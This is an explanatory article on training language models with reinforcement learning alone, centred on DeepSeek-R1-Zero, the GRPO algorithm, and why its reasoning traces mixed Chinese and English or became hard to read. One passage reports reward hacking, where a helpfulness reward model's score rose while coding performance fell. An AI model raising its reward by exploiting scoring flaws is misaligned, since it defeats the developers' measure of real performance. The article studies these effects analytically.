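# Side effects of training language models with reinforcement learning alone, and how multi-stage training corrects them

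## Training after pretraining, and what reinforcement learning alone means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text and code. In post-training, developers train it to answer questions, follow instructions and work through problems, usually by applying several techniques one after another. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of these techniques, reinforcement learning, could produce strong mathematical reasoning without any of the others before it. The model from that experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also mixed languages within a response, and its reasoning was hard to read. Researchers have since tried to explain these side effects, and developers have added training stages meant to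 remove them.

### Learning from examples and learning from scores

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question. Asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009.

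Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest remedy. The developer collects prompts together with the kind of responses the model should give, and trains the model further to predict those responses token by token. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the data differ, and the developer leaves the prompts out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions. Because every token of the example response counts toward the loss, the model learns the response's facts, language, layout and tone together, and also learns to stop when the answer is complete.

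In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. The model learns from these scores alone, without example responses to imitate.

DeepSeek's researchers put both methods into one formula in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a model for mathematics. Write $q$ for the prompt, $o$ for a response of $|o|$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $t$ after all the tokens before it. Training then moves the parameters in the direction

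$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right].$$

The gradient term is the change in parameters that makes a given token more likely, and the weight $w_t$ scales that change. In SFT, the responses come from a chosen dataset and the weight is 1 for every token. In RL, the responses come from the model itself and the weight depends on the reward. A negative weight makes the token less likely.

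This suggests a limit on RL, since it can strengthen only what the model already writes at least occasionally. *DeepSeekMath* reports a result consistent with this limit. After RL, a model with 7 billion parameters did better on majority votes over many samples per question, but the share of questions with at least one correct sample did not improve. The paper concludes that RL made correct responses already within the model's reach more likely, and did not add fundamental ability. The result comes from one fairly small model on two benchmarks, so it may not carry over to much longer training.

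### The older order, and the step DeepSeek left out

The order that became standard comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. Supervised fine-tuning came first, on roughly ten thousand examples by Lambert's count. Next, people compared responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. In the usual form it gives each response a score $r$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference:

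$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

The last step trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and sometimes reinforcement learning from human preferences. It worked well enough that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

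Responses in mathematics and programming can be scored with less effort by using a verifiable reward, which is one that a rule computes. In Lambert's example, the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests. At first, developers added these rewards after the existing training stages. Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build in 2024, went through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training before it was trained with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeekMath* also applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

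DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It did so, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), because solutions written by people are not always the best thing for a model to learn from. They often omit the reflection and checking that went into them. A model that first learns to imitate them may fail to explore other ways of reasoning, including ways that no person would write down.

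The model's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. (An earlier version of DeepSeek's report gave the final figure as 71.0%.) Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to go back over its earlier steps and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of either. The reinforcement learning also took little computation by the field's standards. Lambert estimates that for DeepSeek-R1, the model that followed, it used about 5% as much as pretraining.

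OpenAI had already shown a capable reasoning model, o1. But *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI disclosed neither o1's reasoning nor its training recipe, so outsiders could only guess at what such a model required. DeepSeek published its method and released the models, so anyone could read what a model writes after reinforcement learning alone, including its faults.

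The AIME figure shows that a supervised stage is not necessary for strong reasoning. A matched run that includes the stage would be needed to show that it would have held the model back, as DeepSeek supposed.

RL-only training, also called zero RL, means applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. The base model has still learned from people. DeepSeek-V3-Base had seen a great deal of mathematics and code in pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in its data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly picked up knowledge from other systems. During training, DeepSeek also prompted the model to reason before answering.

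### How GRPO turns scores into training

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional model, usually about as large as the main one, to predict how much reward a partial response will earn. GRPO drops this model. For each question, it samples a group of $G$ outputs and compares each output with the others in the group.

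The measure of comparison is the advantage. If the outputs earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is its reward minus the group mean $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If two of eight outputs are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct output then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage rises to about 2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is also zero in that case, so practical versions such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) include a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. In the basic form of GRPO, every token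 in an output gets the same advantage, regardless of what it contributed to the answer.

The model is then trained to maximise this objective, in the form that DeepSeek gives for R1-Zero:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

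The objective averages over questions and over the outputs in each group. Maximizing it raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of output $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$, the slightly older copy that produced it.

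Clipping limits how much one batch of samples can change the model. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. An output with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once its probability has risen more than 20% above what it was under the older copy that generated it, and an output with a negative advantage stops affecting it once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Changes in the wrong direction are never clipped, so training can always correct them. Each new round of sampling replaces the older copy, so clipping does not limit how far the model can move over thousands of steps.

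The KL penalty keeps the model in training close to a reference model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. GRPO estimates this divergence from the sampled text as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the probability of the text under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The reference is usually the model that reinforcement learning started from. In the older order of training, that model has already learned to write in the style of chosen examples, so the penalty helps preserve that style. In RL-only training, it is the base model, so the penalty keeps the text close to what a base model would write. DeepSeek loosened this constraint by periodically resetting the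 reference to the latest version of the model, and some later work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the penalty.

### Reasoning traces, final answers and their defects

A reasoning model's output has two parts. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text the model writes while working. The final answer is the part addressed to the user. DeepSeek prompted the model to put each part inside its own pair of tags so that a program could tell them apart. Marjanović and colleagues call the trace the model's "thoughts", but caution that they do not take it to resemble human thinking.

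Four kinds of defect recur in such models. Invented examples based on one question can illustrate them all: if a train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45, how long is the journey?

Language mixing means using more than one language in a response that should be in one, not counting formulas and code. For example, a reasoning trace might read, "From 14:10 to 16:10 是两个小时, plus 35 minutes, so 2 h 35 min." The Chinese words mean "is two hours", and the arithmetic is correct.

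Reasoning can be unreadable even when it stays in one language, as in "16:45, ten off, back two, hold 35, yes, joined." The result that follows may be correct, but nobody could check from this how the model reached it. Legibility is how well a person or another model can follow a text. Because it comes in degrees, poor legibility is harder to count than stray Chinese phrases.

An output has a broken or missing format when it lacks the structure the prompt required. For example, the model may work out 2 h 35 min but never close the reasoning section, so a program that looks for a final answer finds none.

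Repetition is the simplest of the four. The model repeats text such as "So 2 h 35 min. Let me check" until the output reaches its length limit.

The effect of a defect depends on whether it is in the reasoning trace or the final answer. A trace half in Chinese matters little to a user who wants only the length of the journey and gets a clear "2 hours 35 minutes". It matters much more to someone who reads the trace to check the model's reasoning or find where it went wrong. A defect in the final answer affects every user. Either part can be defective when the other is fine. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's final answers tended to be of little use because they gave only the bare result, without explaining how to reach it.

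## Why a reward for correct answers leaves readability unprotected

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training reward depended on a correct answer and correctly placed tags, so an output could earn full marks with an unreadable trace and an answer with no explanation. This does not by itself explain why the text became hard to read, because the reward favoured neither readable nor unreadable prose.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's recipe

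DeepSeek put every training question in a short template. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the template as a conversation between a user and an assistant. It requires tagged reasoning followed by a tagged answer, and includes no instructions about language, style or length. DeepSeek kept it minimal to observe how the model would develop without being told to reflect or use a particular method.

The accuracy reward was a verifiable reward, based on reference answers in mathematics and on test cases in programming. So that a program could find a mathematical answer, the model had to put it in a set form, such as inside a box. A separate format reward required the reasoning to stand between its tags. DeepSeek gave the two rewards equal weight and added them:

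$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}.$$

DeepSeek decided against a reward model, partly because it would require extra computation and partly because DeepSeek expected reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. This concern was reasonable, because when DeepSeek later used a reward model for helpfulness while developing DeepSeek-R1, the reward rose while performance on competitive programming problems fell. But the decision left DeepSeek-R1-Zero with neither example responses nor people's comparisons to learn from.

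The reasoning questions consisted of about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in the sciences and 15,000 logic problems. All were in Chinese or English.

For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs at a temperature of 1, drawing each token in proportion to its own probabilities. Uncommon habits therefore appeared in training at about their natural rate. If a model mixed languages in 2% of its outputs, about 28% of groups of 16 would contain at least one mixed output. The KL penalty had a weight $\beta$ of 0.001. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps.

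### The defects that DeepSeek reported

The first version of DeepSeek's report, from January 2025, lists poor readability and language mixing as the model's main drawbacks. It also mentions that responses may lack markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, to highlight the answer. The later version specifies that the model mixed English and Chinese within a single reasoning trace. It adds that the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions, and attributes this to reinforcement learning that covered only reasoning tasks. The model card that accompanied *DeepSeek-R1* also lists "endless repetition".

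DeepSeek's report also describes some outputs from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1 as "chaotic and difficult to read". That model had learned from clean examples before its reinforcement learning began, so a supervised stage at the start did not keep all of the later reasoning readable.

Some differences in style are not defects. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person while solving a problem, whereas DeepSeek-R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek chose the first person for DeepSeek-R1's examples because users found it more engaging, but acknowledged that it might lead users to trust the model more than they should.

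These descriptions include no counts, and some outside users had a different experience. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested DeepSeek-R1-Zero on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and found "little to no evidence of incoherence". It concluded that supervised examples are unnecessary for legible reasoning where answers are easy to check. On the model's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a user named unakar asked for evidence of the problem in *readability and language mixing issues*, after testing many samples that looked normal. The one reply came from a user who had seen mixed languages. These anecdotes can't show how often the defects occur, but ARC Prize's experience suggests that they depend on the kind of question, and that the same training can also leave a model writing clearly.

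The list probably includes two kinds of failing. A base model has never learned to lay out an answer for a reader or to write an essay on request, so missing markdown and weak writing may be existing weaknesses that reinforcement learning did not correct. Language mixing is strictly a side effect only if the model did it more after reinforcement learning than before.

### Four outputs and their advantages

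A hypothetical group of four outputs shows which differences between outputs affect the reward. The example assumes that the format reward, like the accuracy reward, is either 1 or 0, and that the checking program can find a boxed answer even when the tags are missing.

| Output | Accuracy | Format | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in one language, with tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
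| Correct, in mixed languages, with tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Wrong, but readable, with tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Correct and readable, but without tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The mean reward is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Because the reward doesn't depend on language mixing or readability, training raises the probability of the mixed-language output exactly as much as that of the clean one. Even if the wrong output is the best written of the four, with every step explained, training makes all of its tokens less likely, including those in its clear sentences.

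Unlike readability, the tags count toward the reward. With the accuracy reward alone, the totals would be 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the correct output without tags would have an advantage of about +0.58, the same as the other correct outputs. The format reward lowers this to −1. A reward for consistent language could separate the first two outputs in the same way, and DeepSeek used one when it trained DeepSeek-R1.

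A group with equal rewards has no effect on training, so 16 correct and tagged outputs change nothing, even if eight are in clean English and eight switch languages in every sentence. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns only from differences in their tags. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a paper on training models to reason in Greek, reports a similar case, in which roughly 90% of outputs reached the 1,024-token limit before finishing and so counted as incorrect. The accuracy reward then provided almost no training signal, and the run improved only the format and the model's ability to finish within the limit.

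Unlike defects that leave the reward unchanged, endless repetition should lower it. An output that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit contains no final answer and never closes its reasoning section, so it should earn 0 on both counts, less than any output in the table. Training should therefore have made such outputs rarer. In its notes on evaluation, DeepSeek reports that models that write long outputs repeated themselves more with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained only with random sampling, so its training may not have corrected loops that appear under other settings. The reward also does not penalize repetition that stops in time for a correct answer.

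Except for the guess about decoding, all of this follows from the published recipe and a little arithmetic. It shows that the reward permits mixed languages and unreadable reasoning, but something else must favour them for either to become more common.

### How a habit spreads without a reward of its own

Suppose that a model mixes languages in a share $p$ of its outputs to some question. Let $a$ be the average reward of the mixed outputs and $b$ that of the clean ones. The overall average is then $R = pa + (1-p)b$. Treat the tendency to mix as a single adjustable quantity $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training that raises the average reward moves $z$ in proportion to

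$$\frac{dR}{dz} = p(1-p)(a-b).$$

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the step but not its direction. Mixing becomes more common if mixed outputs earn more on average than clean ones, and rarer if they earn less. This is a simplification, since a real model has billions of parameters that affect many habits at once, but it shows three ways a habit can spread.

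One possible explanation is that mixing languages or writing unreadably helps the model reach correct answers. A model might find some steps easier in Chinese and others in English, or do better with private shorthand than with full sentences. The accuracy reward would then reinforce these habits without rewarding them directly. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a more welcome habit that also spread without its own reward. Words associated with checking and reconsidering, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

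It is uncertain whether unreadable text helps in this way. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* concludes from its experiments that models make some use of the unreadable parts of their reasoning. But in the paper's 100 samples per question from QwQ, another reasoning model, a trace's legibility had almost no correlation with the correctness of its answer (0.061 on average). If unreadable text generally worked better than plain language, the unreadable samples should have been correct more often.

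A habit can also spread because it occurs alongside something that helps. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, an Arizona State University computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, points out that the training rewards every token of an output that reaches the correct answer, including tangents and dead ends. He worries that people read too much into the reasoning traces. This way of assigning reward also matters for readability, because a stray Chinese phrase in a correct solution gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

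One correct output that mixes languages would not matter much, since correct outputs that don't mix them earn the same credit. The effect becomes systematic when mixing is more common among correct outputs for some unrelated reason, such as length. As an invented example, suppose that half of a model's traces are long and half are short. The long ones are correct 60% of the time and mix languages 30% of the time, while the short ones are correct 30% of the time and mix languages 10% of the time. Among traces of the same length, mixing makes no difference to accuracy. Mixed traces will still be correct about 53% of the time, against 43% for clean ones, because a larger share of them are long. Training favours long traces, and if the model ends up writing only those, its rate of mixing rises from 20% to 30%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses did become much longer during training, but nobody has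 shown that this is why it mixed languages.

The third possibility is that the rate of mixing drifts by chance. If mixed and clean outputs are equally likely to be correct, $a - b$ is zero and training doesn't change the rate on average. But the model learns from a finite number of samples, in which the two kinds rarely do equally well. For example, suppose a group of 16 outputs has eight correct and two mixed. In about 23% of such groups, both mixed outputs will be correct by chance, and training will make mixing a little more likely. In another 23%, both will be wrong, and training will make mixing a little less likely. Over thousands of steps, these small changes can add up to a considerable one, because the reward doesn't bring the rate back.

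Drift alone, however, should make some models mix languages more and others less. If a model starts with almost no mixing, any visible change will be an increase, but repeated training runs should still end at quite different rates. A steady increase across repeated runs would suggest that mixing helps, or that it accompanies something that does.

The equation and its consequences are derived, but we can only conjecture which of the three routes DeepSeek-R1-Zero took, and several may have operated together. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning and left language consistency out of the reward, consistency gradually worsened, a decline that any of the three routes could produce.

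### The weakness of the KL penalty

DeepSeek's recipe had one component that could hold back habits of any kind, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the estimate of divergence that GRPO uses, and leaving clipping aside, the tendency to mix changes in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{a-b}{\sigma} \;-\; \beta\,(p - p_0),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $p_0$ is the share of outputs in which the reference model would mix languages. The second term pulls the model back toward the reference, and the pull grows with the distance between them.

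At DeepSeek's setting of $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty's pull is slight. Suppose that the reference model mixes languages in 2% of outputs, the model in training does so in 30%, and half of all answers are correct, so that $\sigma$ is about 0.5. The penalty then contributes −0.00028. If mixed outputs are correct just one percentage point more often than clean ones, the reward contributes 0.0042, which is 15 times as much in the opposite direction. Even a tiny benefit, real or coincidental, would therefore overcome the penalty.

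The pull would matter more for a habit that does not affect accuracy. The effects of luck cancel out on average, while the penalty always pushes toward the reference, so over a long run it could bring the model back. But this works only if the reference stays fixed. Each time DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model, $p_0$ became equal to $p$ and the pull fell to zero. After that, the penalty pulled the model toward whatever rate of mixing it had reached at the replacement.

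A run of 10,400 steps contains 26 intervals of 400 steps. If language mixing grew by only a tenth in each interval, a rate of 2% would reach about 24% by the end, yet the penalty would never have had to counter more than a small change. DeepSeek replaced the reference model because a model can move far from where it began over thousands of steps, and it wanted to balance the model's freedom to explore against the stability of training. Keeping the base model as a fixed reference would have restrained language mixing more, but it would also have held back the long, self-correcting reasoning, since both were departures from how the base model wrote.

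At least within this simplified model, the settings imply that the penalty was too weak to prevent mixing. A stronger or fixed penalty might have kept the text readable, but that is conjecture. A penalty cannot make a model write more clearly than its reference.

### Chinese and English in the pretraining data

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of its report published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek writes that the pretraining data of DeepSeek-V3-Base were mostly Chinese and English, and that this "might be the cause" of the language mixing when there is no reward for consistent language. Science News goes further and presents the connection as established.

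The explanation is convincing, at least about which two languages appeared together. Reinforcement learning works on what the model already writes, so a model that had seen only English would have been very unlikely to start reasoning in Chinese. A model trained on a lot of text in both languages, including a great deal of mathematics, could continue an argument in either. The questions may also have contributed, since they came in both languages and DeepSeek's published template is in English. If DeepSeek used that template for its Chinese questions, those prompts already contained both languages.

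But the pretraining data did not change during reinforcement learning, so they cannot explain any increase in language mixing during training. That increase must come from one of the routes above. The data can explain why mixing was possible, and perhaps why it occurred at some low rate from the start. Comparing how often DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero mix languages on the same questions would show how much of the problem was already present in the base model.

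*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites other researchers' findings that reasoning tended to revert to a model's dominant language as training with GRPO and similar methods went on. It also cites a small model in which a reward for accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero. Both results fit the idea that pretraining determines which language a model settles into when the reward doesn't depend on language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a somewhat different problem, because it switched languages partway through a trace. A trace written entirely in the wrong language is still consistent, and someone who knows that language can read it.

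### What the choice of tasks left out

In most of DeepSeek's training tasks, the part of the output that determined the accuracy score was a number, an equation, the letter of a multiple-choice option or a working program, with no natural language. The solution $x = 7$ is equally correct after a page of English, Chinese or fragments. Programs offer only slightly more protection, because the code has to run but the compiler ignores the comments, which can be in any language or in none. In a translation or a letter, by contrast, the language is part of what makes the response correct.

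DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of the training set because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct. Problems that end in a number are easier to score because the program can ignore the argument. In a proof, the argument is the answer, and it fails if a competent reader cannot follow it. Excluding proofs made the reward reliable, but it also removed the tasks in which clear writing would have counted.

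The same choice explains why the final answers were so bare. Once the model had put the result in its box, further explanation could not raise the reward, and nothing else in DeepSeek's training encouraged it. DeepSeek gives a similar explanation for the weak performance on essays and open-ended questions. It used its collection of general questions, which included creative writing and role-playing, to train DeepSeek-R1 but not DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It is unclear whether the base model had learned to write better prose in pretraining and reinforcement learning then damaged it, or whether the model never learned to write for a user.

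Multiple-choice questions further weaken the connection between trace and reward, because a model can guess. DeepSeek's science questions had between four and eight options. With four options, random guessing would produce an average of four correct outputs in a group of 16. If all 16 have their tags, each of the four correct outputs has an advantage of about +1.73, and training reinforces its whole trace, although the trace had nothing to do with the answer. Guessing therefore adds to the random variation that makes drift possible, but it does not favour bad reasoning, because unlucky guesses would cancel out the effect over many questions.

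*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested how rewarding correct answers affects the reasoning that precedes them. The researchers trained models on ReasoningGym, a collection of reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They measured whether a model's answer depends on its trace, and whether the trace contains enough reliable information to lead an independent checker to the same answer. Neither measure is quite the same as readability, but a trace that no checker can use is of little help to a human reader. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers' tentative explanation is that models can solve many of these tasks without the written reasoning.

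## Mixed languages in released models

DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages, but did not publish how often. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between Chinese and English in ten models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-R1 and the base model for both. Several reasoning models mixed languages often, but R1-Zero did so in fewer problems than R1, contrary to what DeepSeek's account suggests. They also argue that mixing helps models reason, in which case training it away would weaken their reasoning. Other researchers have concluded that mixing makes reasoning worse.

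### A rule for counting switches

The questions came from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems at high school and early university level. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, translated them into Chinese, and the researchers checked the translations by hand. Each model then answered the problems in both languages.

To find the language switches, a program first removed text that belongs to no particular language, such as formulas, digits and Greek letters. It then looked for runs of Chinese characters and runs of Latin letters, ignoring Latin runs that were probably mathematics, such as single letters, "sin", or the "ABC" of a triangle. It recorded a switch wherever a run in one script followed a run in the other.

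Under this rule, a single English word in a Chinese solution, even the name Cauchy, makes two switches, into English and back, and the whole problem then counts as mixed. But the program records no switch if a model answers a Chinese question entirely in English, so Li and colleagues also measured the share of tokens outside the language of the prompt.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Chinese problems with a switch | Switches per Chinese problem | Tokens outside the prompt's language (Chinese problems) | English problems with a switch |
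|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
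| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, including verifiable rewards | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT on R1's outputs | 23.6% | 2.46 | 0.31% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on R1's outputs | 21.2% | 1.94 | 0.24% | 0.0% |

No model except DeepSeek-V3-Base switched languages on more than 0.6% of English questions, so these figures mostly describe English words in Chinese solutions.

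The study's argument relies on a comparison of Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The rate of language mixing was 14.8% in the base model, 8.8% in the instruct model, which had supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and 77.4% in QwQ-32B-Preview, the earlier of two reasoning models. Li and colleagues attribute the instruct model's low rate to its training data, because people write example responses mostly in one language and prefer responses in one language. Verifiable rewards include no such preference. Reasoning models also write longer responses, which leave more room for switches, but length can't explain the whole difference, because QwQ-32B-Preview switched about once every 217 tokens and the instruct model about once every 1,987. The researchers suspect that the developers of the later QwQ-32B added some constraint on language.

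### What the switches look like

Li and colleagues read QwQ-32B-Preview's responses and sorted the language switches into four patterns. In the most common pattern, a short English word or phrase appeared in a Chinese sentence, apparently because it was more precise or compact. For example, the model wrote "undefined" for a division by zero. Chinese has two usual equivalents, but one can also mean "meaningless" and the other "not yet defined". Each also takes two tokens, while "undefined" takes one.

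The model also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division". It put stock phrases like "wait a minute" and "Final Answer" into solutions that were otherwise in Chinese, perhaps because they appeared in its fine-tuning examples. When a line of reasoning failed, it sometimes switched entirely to English. This tended to happen on harder problems, and the model often still did not solve them.

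The study does not count how often each pattern occurs, which makes it hard to tell how often switching was useful. Switching to a more exact word might help a model avoid a mistake, but a "Final Answer" label cannot have helped, because the solution was already finished. The complete change to English is harder to judge, because a difficult problem can cause both the switch and the wrong answer. Longer responses, which tended to belong to harder problems, contained more switches in total and slightly more per token.

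### Why R1 might switch more often than R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1 on clean examples and rewarded it for consistent language, yet R1 switched languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause may be greedy decoding, which they used instead of random sampling.

The decoding setting could matter a good deal. If an English word has a probability of 20% at some point and a Chinese word has 60%, random sampling will produce the English word a fifth of the time and greedy decoding will never produce it. But the researchers used the same setting for both models, so it explains the reversal only if R1-Zero's switches were mostly unlikely choices like the English word here, while R1's were mostly the most probable continuation. That is plausible if R1's later training made a few English phrases habitual, but the study doesn't report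 running both models with random sampling, which would settle the question.

The result also depends on the measure. R1-Zero produced a larger share of tokens outside the prompt's language than R1 did (0.82% against 0.38%), which agrees with DeepSeek's account. But a mixed response from R1 switched languages about 16 times on average, and one from R1-Zero about twice. So R1-Zero either switched seldom but stayed in English for long passages, or answered a few Chinese questions wholly in English. Four such responses out of 500 would be enough to produce a figure of about 0.8%. R1's switches were mostly for a word or two. A Chinese reader would probably have more trouble with the long English passages.

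The two models differ in several other ways. R1's training included supervised fine-tuning, a wider range of tasks and a reward for helpfulness. Its responses to the Chinese problems were also about 30% longer in a comparison that cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, so it had more opportunities to switch languages at least once. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of any one difference on the rate of mixing. It also doesn't test the effect of reinforcement learning, because both models were trained with it.

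R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base make a better pair for that purpose, because they differ only in reinforcement learning. The base model switched languages in 32.2% of the Chinese problems, about three times as many as R1-Zero, and wrote a larger share of its text outside Chinese. Taken literally, these figures mean that reinforcement learning made mixing rarer. Li and colleagues set the base model's figures aside because it rambled about irrelevant things and often failed to stop, which is a fair reason to distrust them. But without those figures, their claim that reinforcement learning triggers mixing has no support from the one pair of models that differ only in that training.

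The claim therefore depends largely on the Qwen models. The researchers acknowledge the same difficulty there and call their conclusion preliminary, because models trained with verifiable rewards usually go through other training stages too. The two distilled models complicate the claim further. DeepSeek made them by supervised fine-tuning on R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning of their own. They still switched languages in more than a fifth of the Chinese problems, so a model can evidently pick up the habit from examples.

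### Checkpoints from one training run

To see how mixing develops, Li and colleagues tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, on MATH500 problems in English. The checkpoints came from Tina-Open-RS1, which other researchers had made by training a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 with GRPO, adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

| Training step | Responses with mixing | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
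|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

According to the study, GRPO made mixed responses more likely because they earned higher rewards. This is the simplest way for a habit to spread without being rewarded directly, and the first four rows fit it. The study describes mixed responses as doing "consistently" better, but they did worse at step 1,200.

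That exception may mean little because the sample is small. Every percentage in the table is a whole multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses at each checkpoint and only nine without mixing at step 1,200. The small sample weakens the other rows just as much. If the responses came from several questions, the comparison also didn't hold the question constant. The study measures each score against the average of all responses at a checkpoint, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same question. If the model mixed languages more on easier problems, mixed responses would score higher even if mixing didn't help.

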